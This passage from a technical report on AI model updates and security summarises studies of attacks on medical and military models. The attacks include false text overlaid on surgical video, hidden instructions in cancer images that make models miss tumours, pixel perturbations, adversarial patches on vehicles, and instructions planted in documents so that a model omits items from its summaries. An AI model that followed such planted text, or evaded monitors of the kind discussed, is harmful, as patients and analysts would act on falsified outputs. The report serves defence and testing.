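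The effect of compression differs between models. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), quantization made a Llama model comply with harmful requests less often and a Qwen model more often. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) found almost no effect on a model that interprets EEGs. Its accuracy under attack stayed within 22–24% after pruning or quantization.

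Distillation can remove some backdoors, as the TrojAI programme found, but it can also weaken other defences. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling a Gemma model on harmless conversations raised the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 35 percentage points. When the training text left out the usual chat formatting, the increase was only 3 points. Lee and Chung note in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that using a more robust original model often fails to make the distilled model more robust and sometimes makes it less so.

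### Certifying that only the declared behaviour changed

Regression tests cover only the cases a developer thought to include. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to check that an update has changed nothing beyond what the developer intended:

1. Before training, the developer describes the set of inputs on which behaviour should change and publishes a hash of the description, so that nobody can redraw it later.
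2. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same live traffic.
3. The operator counts the inputs outside the declared set on which the two versions decide differently. Their share of all inputs outside the set is the leakage.

The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares two versions. If no decision outside the set changes, 172 inputs are enough to certify leakage below 2% with 95% confidence. This kind of evidence could support advance approval of updates, which US regulators already allow for medical devices.

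Ordinary updates can change decisions they were not meant to affect, a problem called leakage. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects changed. An accuracy test would have missed the problem, because accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of the decisions had switched between right and wrong. Leakage fell to between 1.4% and 3.3% when they added a training penalty for departing from the old version on ordinary prompts. With the strongest penalty, leakage was certified to be below 5% after 650 inputs, but the model lost part of its small medical improvement.

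Small unintended changes can add up over successive updates. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared sets differed from the original model's, compared with 4.3% when the updates included the penalty.

The certificate is limited as a security check because it counts good and bad changes alike and covers ordinary traffic, in which attacks are rare. An update that introduced a backdoor could pass if the trigger never appeared in the sample. The method also fails for open-ended chat. Processing prompts in different batches was enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update received a certificate.

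### How many tests a claim needs

A version that passes every test may still have a weakness that the tests missed by chance. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of seeing no successes in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When none of n attacks succeeds, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. One success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

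Finding rare failures takes far more tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing a widely used set of 313 prompts without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

The rule also requires independent trials, and 300 variants of one attack may count as little more than one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' published attack rates of zero or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, so neither number can be used directly as n in the formula.

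Even a reliable test result applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. For example, a test using three hundred emails with planted instructions does not measure how the model handles instructions hidden in images.

Many developers compare versions and release the update unless the tests show statistically significant harm, so a harmful update is more likely to pass a small, uncertain test than a large one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new version is really 20 points worse, the developer would tolerate a loss of 5, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The usual rule would release this version 56% of the time, while requiring evidence that the loss is below 5 points would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

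Zhang and colleagues also simulated updates that affected 32 groups of users and were slightly too harmful to one of them. The usual rule released 99.7% of these updates and the stricter rule 2.6%. Even a strict rule is more likely to pass a harmful update when many candidates are tested on the same data. With 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed 97.5% of the time until the researchers tightened the threshold to account for the number tested.

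The stricter rule keeps the old version whenever the evidence is insufficient, as it did in all their experiments with real images. For a security update, that would leave the known weakness in place. A developer facing an active attack may therefore reasonably accept a larger loss on ordinary cases, but should choose the limit on that loss before seeing the results.

### Releasing the update

The developer first runs the fixed attack suite and ordinary test cases, and searches for backdoors. If an old attack works again, the developer sends the version back for more training. Next, testers design new adaptive attacks against the finished version, and they repeat both steps after any further change. They add the attacks that succeed to the suite for the next update.

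The new version then runs beside the old one in a shadow deployment. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 2,000 cases, the new version's accuracy across all 2,000 can be at most 3 points lower, and experts need to check only the 60. In Balachandran's experiments, when an audit needed expert checking, experts checked a median of 327 cases, compared with 2,906 when they checked cases at random. This comparison works for fixed answers but not for open-ended text, and it can't reveal a weakness that nobody attacks during the trial.

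In a staged rollout, a few sites receive the update before the rest. Suppose a system runs at 100 sites, each making 400 decisions a day, and 5 sites use the new version for five days. Those 5 sites make 10,000 decisions, so a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 should appear about 10 times. The fault will have affected 5 sites instead of 100.

The delay leaves the other 95 sites exposed for five more days. If attackers affect one decision per site every 50 days, they will affect about 9 or 10 decisions at those sites during the delay. When an attack is already under way, the developer can shorten the first stage or start with the sites under attack. Withholding details of the weakness until every site has the update is also sensible, because an attacker could use them against sites that are still waiting.

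Each site needs to know that the files it installs are the ones the developer tested. The developer signs a hash of the files with a private cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature should cover everything that affects a decision, including the weights, the code that prepares inputs, the thresholds and the filter settings. A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the backdoored model too.

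Old versions still have valid signatures, so an attacker who controls the update channel could install one with a known weakness. Sites can prevent this by refusing any version older than the current one unless an authorised person approves a rollback.

### When rollback restores the old weakness

Rolling back to the previous version restores the old weakness if the fix was in the new weights. In the example with 2,000 cases, a rollback would protect the 80 newly vulnerable cases again but expose the 180 that the update had protected. The attack may also be public by the time of the rollback.

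If a separate filter also blocks the attack, the operator can roll back the model and keep the filter. Temporary filters should therefore stay in place until the new version has proved reliable. The operator should also run the current attack suite on the old model with the filter before a rollback is needed, because the two may not have been tested together.

Another option is to run both versions for a while and send every disagreement to a person. An attacker who wants a wrong decision to go unnoticed then has to fool both versions with the same input. In the example, at least one version withstands attack on 1,120 + 80 + 180 = 1,380 cases, or 69%, compared with 65% for the new version alone. Running both versions doubles the computation needed, and the attacker can still create work for the reviewers by causing disagreements.

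### When a supplier changes a hosted model

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a supplier's update can change how a product behaves without any visible change to the product's own code. In regulated fields, a significant change may require a new assessment or a report to the regulator. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, asked 128 practitioners to review 43 requirements for robustness audits. The practitioners' comments added only one requirement, which concerned components that outside suppliers control.

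The simplest protection is to request a fixed version of the model by number, if the supplier offers one. The operator can also detect changes by sending the same questions every day and comparing the answers with stored ones. Usama and Qadir found that reprocessing the same questions in different batches changed 0.7% to 0.95% of multiple-choice answers, even though the model was the same. With 500 questions and a rate of 0.9%, the operator should expect 4 or 5 changed answers a day, with a standard deviation of about 2, so it would be reasonable to set the alarm at 11 or more. Ten publicly available fine-tuned models differed from their base models on 6% to 14% of decisions, which would mean 30 to 70 changed answers out of 500.

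Jailbreak prompts can help an operator check whether the supplier has switched to a different base model. Chang and colleagues used 50 prompts, with 20 answers to each, to identify a model's pretraining run from among 75 with 98% accuracy. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the method is of little use for detecting changes to later training. An operator should get the supplier's permission first, because such prompts may look like an attack.

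Once the operator detects a change, it should run the attack suite and new adaptive tests. Until the tests finish, staff can approve important actions themselves, or the operator can switch to another supplier's model that it has already tested. An operator that can't accept unannounced changes can run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the weights change only when it chooses, but it must then make every security update itself.

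## Medical systems

An updated model protects a hospital only once staff have installed it, which can take a long time. The manufacturer has to check that the change is safe for patients, a regulator may have to review it, and the hospital has to find a time when it can do without the equipment. Until then, the old version keeps influencing diagnoses and treatment.

### Who might attack, and what has happened so far

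Researchers have repeatedly fooled medical models in experiments, but the documented attacks on hospitals are mostly ordinary computer crime. Brundage reports in *Operation Patchlight* that 61% of US hospitals say ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, has affected their clinical care, and 17% say it has led to serious harm to patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* describes a 2026 survey in which 41% of respondents had experienced a network intrusion that forced them to isolate devices.

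There are no comparable figures for attacks on the models themselves. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* that little evidence exists on how common such attacks are or how much harm they do. They may be rare, or hospitals may not be noticing them. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by DNSFilter which found that health-care firms rely on AI systems they don't monitor carefully. DNSFilter sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

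In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) name cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as potential attackers. A blackmailer may only need to convince a hospital that it can no longer trust its results. A state might want to disrupt care during a conflict or harm one particular patient. Insiders can skip the hardest part of the attack because they already have access to images and notes.

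Billing fraud is another plausible motive. A clinic that earns money from each procedure could alter a healthy patient's image so that an insurer's model approves treatment. Digital signatures would do little to prevent this, because the clinic could alter the image before signing it.

### From the scanner to the clinician

A medical image usually passes through several systems before anyone acts on it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside clinics often send images to hospitals on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor sends to an online model. Zhang and colleagues consider the connection between the surgical camera and the model the most likely point of attack during an operation. For written records, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that imported notes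 could contain instructions that a language model later processes.

| Where the change happens | What an attacker could do | Who receives the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clinic | Alter an image or letter before sending it | Model and clinician |
| Hospital archive | Replace a stored image or edit a note | Model and clinician |
| Connection to the model | Add text to a video, or change the question | Possibly only the model |
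| Connection back to the clinician | Replace the model's answer | Clinician, alongside the genuine image |

If only the model receives the altered image, a clinician who looks at the original can still reach the right diagnosis. If the image was altered before it reached the archive, the clinician and the model may both rely on the altered version. Retraining would not help in the second case, because the model's output is correct for the image it received, so the hospital has to protect the connection that carries images to the archive.

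### False text in surgical video

Zhang and colleagues tested four vision-language models (language models that can also interpret images or video) on 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The eight tasks included finding a surgical sponge left in the abdomen, detecting polyps and assessing a surgeon's skill.

The text attack added a false statement to the question. In the visual attacks, a small box in the corner of the video displayed a false result, as if another program had already analysed the picture. The box appeared in the first frame, the last frame, the first half of the video or the whole video. The table shows accuracy averaged over all tasks and three runs, where 1 means every answer was correct.

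| Model | No attack | False text in the question | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Accuracy could fall far below 50% because of how the researchers chose the clips. In the main tests for sponges, needles, specimen bags, bleeding and polyps, every clip contained what the model had to find. A model that always followed the false text would therefore score zero on those tasks.

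Altering a single frame lowered every model's accuracy, so a hospital that checks only occasional frames could easily miss the attack.

The false text mostly stated a finding and gave the model no instructions, so a detector trained to recognise planted instructions might miss it. Blocking all text in surgical video would also cause problems, since genuine equipment displays readings there.

### Bleeding missed and bleeding invented

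In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether false text could make the models report bleeding where there was none, as well as miss it where there was. They used ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without, and displayed the wrong answer throughout each clip.

| Model | Bleeding clips, no attack | Bleeding clips, attacked | Clips without bleeding, no attack | Clips without bleeding, attacked |
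|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The attack worked in both directions on all four models. Qwen reported bleeding in almost every clip that had none. Each group had only ten clips, so a change in the answers to one clip moves the score by 0.10. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

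The attack also worked when the text was disguised as a reading from surgical equipment. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on bleeding clips was again 0.50, and Qwen's was 0.58. The two Gemini models did better against this version, scoring 0.90 and 0.93.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a final answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The researchers suggest that a monitor could raise an alarm when these intermediate assessments contradict the final answer. However, the attack often corrupted the assessments too. GPT-o4-mini-high assessed flow correctly in only 37% of cases, which matches the accuracy of its final answers, so a monitor comparing the two would probably miss many failures.

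The researchers ran these tests in February 2026 on models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released newer ones since. The models were general-purpose systems without approval for clinical use, and the clips were far shorter than a real operation. The results therefore don't predict how often an attack would work in an operating theatre today, but they show what a hospital should test before letting such a model advise a surgeon.

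### Hidden text in cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues made 594 attacks on four earlier models, using images of 18 confirmed cancers. The images included CT and MRI scans, ultrasounds, skin photographs and microscope slides. Each attack contained an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, placed in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
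|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective on the Claude models. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment didn't measure whether an attacker could make the models report cancer in healthy patients.

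The researchers tried two defences that don't require retraining, separately and together. One was a prompt that told the model to behave ethically, and the other was a second copy of the model that checked the first copy's answer for manipulation. Neither worked for three of the models, but the ethical prompt reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy may have been ineffective because it has the same weaknesses as the first and receives the same altered image.

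In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested later models on 18 cancer cases covering the same kinds of image. They compared prompt injection with small changes to the pixels. For the figures below, they computed the pixel changes on other models and tried them on the target model.

| Model | Successful prompt injections | Successful pixel changes |
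|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, a medical model | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable to prompt injection but resisted most of the pixel changes. A hospital that chose a model using only one of these tests could therefore badly misjudge the model's resistance to the other kind of attack.

Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to prompt injection, but their evidence, from one medical model and 18 cases, is weak. More than 80% of pixel attacks succeeded against MedGemma when the researchers had full access to it. Any attacker can get the same access to a model with public weights.

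### Small changes to pixels

Models built for a single medical task can't follow planted instructions but are vulnerable to adversarial examples like those in the first section. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, studied a malaria detector small enough to run on a portable microscope. They trained and tested it on 27,558 cell images and compressed it by quantization.

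The compressed model was 97.90% accurate on ordinary images. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attacker knew the model and adjusted the pixels in many small steps. Accuracy was still 81% when the researchers computed the changes on a substitute model.

Keeping the weights secret helped in this experiment, but a manufacturer shouldn't rely on secrecy, especially if the model is built on a public backbone. Someone who gets hold of a portable device may also be able to copy the weights from it.

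A second source of information can make a model harder to fool. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, combined chest X-rays with written reports to decide whether a patient was healthy. They measured performance with the F1 score, which here runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses disease or raises false alarms.

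Small changes to the X-ray reduced the image-only model's score to 0. A system that trained separate image and text models and then learned how to weigh their answers fell only from 93.73 to 92.25. Under the same attack, a system that simply added the two models' output scores got 14.65.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because the written reports included the radiologist's findings and overall impression, which often contained the answer. The system could therefore do well even if the X-ray was useless. Replacing words in the reports with synonyms lowered the best system's score to 33.04. A second source protects a model only if the attacker can't change it too and it would be available before the diagnosis.

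### Whether clinicians would notice

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that doctors check critical decisions, while Zhang and colleagues argue that watching the video display isn't a sufficient safeguard. Neither experiment measured how often clinicians notice an attack, though Clusmann and colleagues describe their faint and tiny text as not obvious to human observers.

The more direct evidence comes from images altered to suggest a different diagnosis. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used software to add or remove lung cancers in CT scans. Three radiologists misread more than nine in ten of the altered scans, and still misread most after learning about the attack.

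Clinicians may be less helpless against the other attacks. Mirsky's software changed the medical evidence itself, whereas a planted status message or a faint pattern of pixels leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist can make the right diagnosis without noticing the manipulation. To do so, the radiologist has to examine the image independently, preferably before seeing the model's answer. A quick look to confirm the answer offers less protection.

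Independent reading also uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so hospitals may have to limit it to decisions that are hard to reverse. During surgery, there may be no time for a second opinion.

Goh and colleagues recommend that language models able to act on records have limited permissions and need a clinician's approval for important actions. A discharge assistant, for example, could draft a change to a patient's medication but couldn't enter it in the record. The clinician should see the original notes along with the draft, because a false statement in an imported letter can produce a draft that looks sensible.

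### Security patches and changes to the model

How quickly a manufacturer can fix a medical device depends partly on what it has to change. An ordinary cybersecurity patch might fix a vulnerability in the device's operating system without changing the model or its outputs. Under its guidance on software changes to devices already on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally lets manufacturers document a change without a new submission if the change strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device.

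Retraining a model can change the diagnoses of patients whose data nobody has tampered with. If retraining could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally has to file a new marketing submission, an application to sell the modified device. The manufacturer also has to assess the medical effects of adding an input filter that can reject scans.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The plan is optional, and the guidance applies to all three main US routes to market for devices. An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control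 Plan* (2024), names the three parts as follows:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. These methods have to keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations".
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

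Suppose a company sells a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan could describe retraining the network on adversarial examples. The protocol might allow accuracy on unaltered images to fall by at most 1 percentage point overall and 2 points in any listed patient group, and require a minimum accuracy under adaptive attacks. The impact assessment would discuss the pneumonias that a less accurate model might miss.

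FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 version, describes two conditions for releasing an update without a new submission. The approved plan must have specified the change, and the company must have followed the plan's methods and met its performance requirements. The company can then document the change and release the update. Otherwise, it has to assess the update under the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

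### Whether a plan can cover an unforeseen attack

A plan can't list an attack that nobody has invented, but it may be able to cover the fix. If someone finds a new way to choose pixel changes, the company that makes the pneumonia device might respond with the retraining its plan already describes.

The FDA asks that an update plan describe specific modifications, so a promise to "retrain against future attacks" would probably be too vague. A defence that required a different network architecture, a new kind of input or a filter that refused some scans could also fall outside the plan. Changing the plan generally requires another submission. The FDA says a shorter submission, called a special 510(k), may be suitable when well-established methods exist for evaluating the change.

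Performance requirements can also block a security fix. If adversarial training reduced a medical model's accuracy on clean inputs as much as it did for the average model in Bunzel's comparison, the model would fail the limits in the example, even if it resisted the attack. The limits protect ordinary patients, but the manufacturer would need another way to contain the attack while it developed a better version or applied for approval.

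Manufacturers can prepare by including several kinds of fix in the first plan, such as retraining, changing a threshold and checking the image for unexpected text. They can also define a test for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The 2024 version's examples include software for patient monitoring, skin lesions and ventilator settings.

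The rules for generative models are less settled. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. It acknowledged that these devices may carry risks that other AI devices don't. A discussion paper doesn't create new obligations, so it doesn't settle how a manufacturer should handle a new prompt injection.

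The possible responses therefore move at different speeds:

| Response | Who can make it | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model | Hospital | Finding staff to do its work |
| Restrict its connections or permissions | Hospital, sometimes with the supplier | Checking that care can continue |
| Replace a model on the supplier's servers | Supplier | The hospital's own tests |
| Patch the device's ordinary software | Manufacturer, then hospital | Validation and installation |
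| Retrain the model within an approved plan | Manufacturer, then hospital | Training, testing and installation |
| Make a significant change outside the plan | Manufacturer, regulator, then hospital | The new submission, then installation |

### The 491-day figure

An update may be available long before it is installed. A June 2026 announcement by the device maker Siemens Healthineers put the average time to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment at 491 days (Hodson, 2026). The announcement cites Brundage's essay, which links to slides from a 2024 event held by ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. These slides appear to be the original source. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* confirms that the agency published slides for that event.

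Neither Hodson nor Brundage explains how the average was calculated, which hospitals and devices it covers, or whether the count starts when someone discovers the flaw or when the manufacturer releases the patch. ARPA-H itself is more cautious, stating on its programme page that health-care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale". The average is best used as a rough sign that delays are long. It also concerns ordinary software, so it doesn't show how long hospitals take to install a retrained model.

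For comparison, Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that companies in general took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. This median isn't directly comparable with an average, because a few very old devices can raise an average well above the median. If nine devices take 43 days each and a tenth device takes 4,500 days, the median is 43 days but the average is about 489.

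The difference between 43 and 491 days still matters if many devices really wait that long. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same vulnerable model, and attackers manipulate one case at each hospital every 50 days. They would affect 86 cases in 43 days and 982 in 491 days.

According to Hodson, hospital security teams often lack the staff to install every available update, and clinical staff delay some because they fear disruption. ARPA-H adds that hospitals have huge numbers of connected devices and can't easily take them out of use for testing.

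Installing a patch without the manufacturer's approval can be dangerous too. *Software Patches for Medical Devices*, by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, warns that patches the manufacturer hasn't validated can make a device faulty, stop it working, or affect how it exchanges data with other equipment.

In *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, ARPA-H announces up to $43 million for ten teams to research ways to secure equipment in days instead of months. Some of the teams plan to build digital copies of medical devices so that a hospital can see what a patch would do before installing it.

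### Protecting equipment that can't be updated

A hospital usually can't repair or replace the software in an imaging system it has bought. An article from the security organisation RSA Conference concludes that the hospital's realistic options are to contain any flaw and pressure the supplier. The article also recommends requiring suppliers to disclose the components in their products and to state whether each new security warning applies to those products. For AI products, the contract should also cover the base model and its version.

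*If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with the security researcher Davy Preuveneers about these problems. Many medical devices behave in an unusual but predictable way, which makes abnormal activity easier to detect. For example, if a scanner normally sends images only to the archive, the hospital can block all other connections and raise an alarm if the scanner attempts one.

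This limits where an attacker can alter data but doesn't make the model more robust. An adversarial image that arrives from an outside clinic would still pass through the permitted connection. For such images, the hospital needs to check the images themselves or have a clinician read them independently.

Containment is also hard to maintain. Healthcare Innovation notes that clinical networks are complex and that much of their infrastructure predates today's networked threats. Preuveneers describes hospital workstations that stay logged in for a whole shift, and emergency access that lets staff open a record first and account for it afterwards. Removing these shortcuts could delay treatment, and busy staff tend to work around obstructive controls. A security measure that requires extra steps from clinicians may therefore protect less in practice than in a test.

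For a model that reads surgical video, Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the connection from the camera and checking frames for unexpected text before the model receives them. A hospital could add both safeguards around an older model, provided the manufacturer confirms that they don't disrupt the device. The hospital should also decide in advance who can switch the model off and how staff will work without it.

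### Which failures matter most

The ranking below is based on how badly a failure caused by an attack or update could harm each patient, how many patients it could affect and how long it could go unnoticed. Loss of service would rank first by documented harm alone, because ransomware has already disrupted care at many hospitals.

The most serious flaws are those shared by many hospitals, because one working attack can affect patients at every hospital that uses the same product. Each hospital may see only one or two odd cases and treat them as bad luck. Manufacturers are in the best position to notice the pattern, but only if hospitals report suspicious cases and keep the original images.

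An attack that makes a model miss disease can look like ordinary error. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers and examines 1,000 patients with cancer in a year. It will miss about 100 without any attack, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by 9 or 10, so the total won't reveal five more misses caused by an attacker. Doctors may not find the missed cancers until months later, when treatment is less likely to work. An attack on one chosen patient is even harder to detect through statistics.

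Loss of service ranks third. It can delay treatment for every patient in a department, and Hodson mentions cancelled procedures and ambulances sent elsewhere. An attacker can cause it by locking up the equipment or making a filter reject many scans, and a rushed update can cause it too. It ranks below missed disease because staff notice the outage immediately and can switch to paper records, other equipment or another hospital.

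An update that worsens results for one group of patients ranks fourth. This can happen without an attacker, and the harm continues for as long as the new version is in use. Suppose a model's detection rate rises from 90% to 91% overall, but falls from 90% to 80% in a group that makes up 5% of the patients with the disease. The average would still improve because the rate for everyone else would rise to about 91.6%. This failure doesn't rank higher mainly because testing for negative flips within each group can reveal it before release. Small groups need extra test cases because a difference measured in only a handful of patients isn't reliable.

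False alarms that lead to needless treatment rank last, although they can seriously injure an individual patient. Doctors usually order another scan or a biopsy before treating a suspected cancer, which gives them a chance to catch the mistake. The ranking would differ in an operating theatre, where a false report of bleeding could lead a surgeon to change the procedure within seconds. Staff also learn to ignore a model that often raises false alarms, so they may not act on a real warning.

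## Defence systems

An army has to expect attempts to fool its models, although a hospital may never face anyone who wants to do so. The army's opponent always has a reason to attack and may capture working copies of the system. Most attacks have to work through the physical objects that a camera or radar records.

Armed forces use neural networks to find vehicles and aircraft in drone and satellite images, and to guide drones towards targets. They also use language models to summarise reports and intercepted messages. Some machines now act with little human help. In October, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) described a US Army test of robots that can find targets and coordinate attacks.

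Public evidence about attacks on such systems is scarce. *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Secrecy is part of the reason. Armies will want to save any method of fooling an opponent's drones for a war, and they won't want to advertise failures of their own.

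Language models are the easiest of these systems for an opponent to reach, because the opponent writes much of the text they process. An instruction planted in a captured document or on a foreign website might make the model leave one military unit out of its summary. The summary would still look sensible, and nothing in it would alert the analyst to the omission. Analysts can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the original documents in full, but that doesn't help if the opponent plants a false report that would also convince a person.

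### What a printed pattern has to survive

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to make a model miss or misidentify an object. It is unrelated to a software patch. Like the stickers on the stop sign in the first section, it has to work after printing, at a distance, under changing angles and light, and with camera noise.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built three physical limits into the design of a decal for a vehicle's roof: the colours a particular printer can produce, the size of the flat panel, and the detail lost with altitude. For the last of these, they calculated how many elements of the pattern fall within the width of one image pixel:

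ρ = R·g / s

The number of pattern elements that fall within one pixel's width is ρ = Rg/s, where R is the number of elements across the pattern, s is the pattern's width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, also in metres. A pattern 2 metres wide with 256 elements across, seen by a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres, gives ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2. Fine detail is useless to the attacker at that height because the camera blends about seven elements into each pixel's width, and the whole pattern is only 36 pixels wide in the image.

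When the researchers printed their decals and photographed them, they detected no effect on the model. The test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate the simulation had predicted, since the results were compatible with a rate of up to 13.3%. Their comparison with control patterns of the same size is more informative. Most of the apparent success against object detectors came from having any object on the roof, and the optimised design added at most 2.6 percentage points.

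Other printed patterns have worked better. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector to which they had full access. In simulation, strips laid around a car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by up to 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof worked better than the strips, reducing the detector's confidence to about 20% to 34% of its normal level. Defenders who rely on simulation may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

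The evidence for attacks at close range is more convincing. *AdvTiles* (2026) reported physical tests in which patterned clothing evaded person detectors more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. A ground robot or a low-flying drone would see such clothing from much closer than a reconnaissance aircraft would.

Someone wearing an adversarial pattern also has to hide from people. *VFACamou* (2026) points out that human observers easily notice many of these patterns, which makes them hard to use in the field. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns with a limited set of colours, closer to real military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they provide physical stealth.

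### RAND's field test

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could use adversarial patches to hide a valuable vehicle from US sensors (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). They attached patches to a Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors tested.

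Patches inserted digitally reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at 100 feet, detectors in the study's examples split a Jeep into two objects rather than missing it. The researchers estimate that hiding something from a distant reconnaissance aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

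They also argue that video makes it harder to hide a vehicle. If an attack works on 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector should still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds (1 / (30 × 0.01)). This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but successive frames share nearly the same angle and light, so the real gaps could be much longer.

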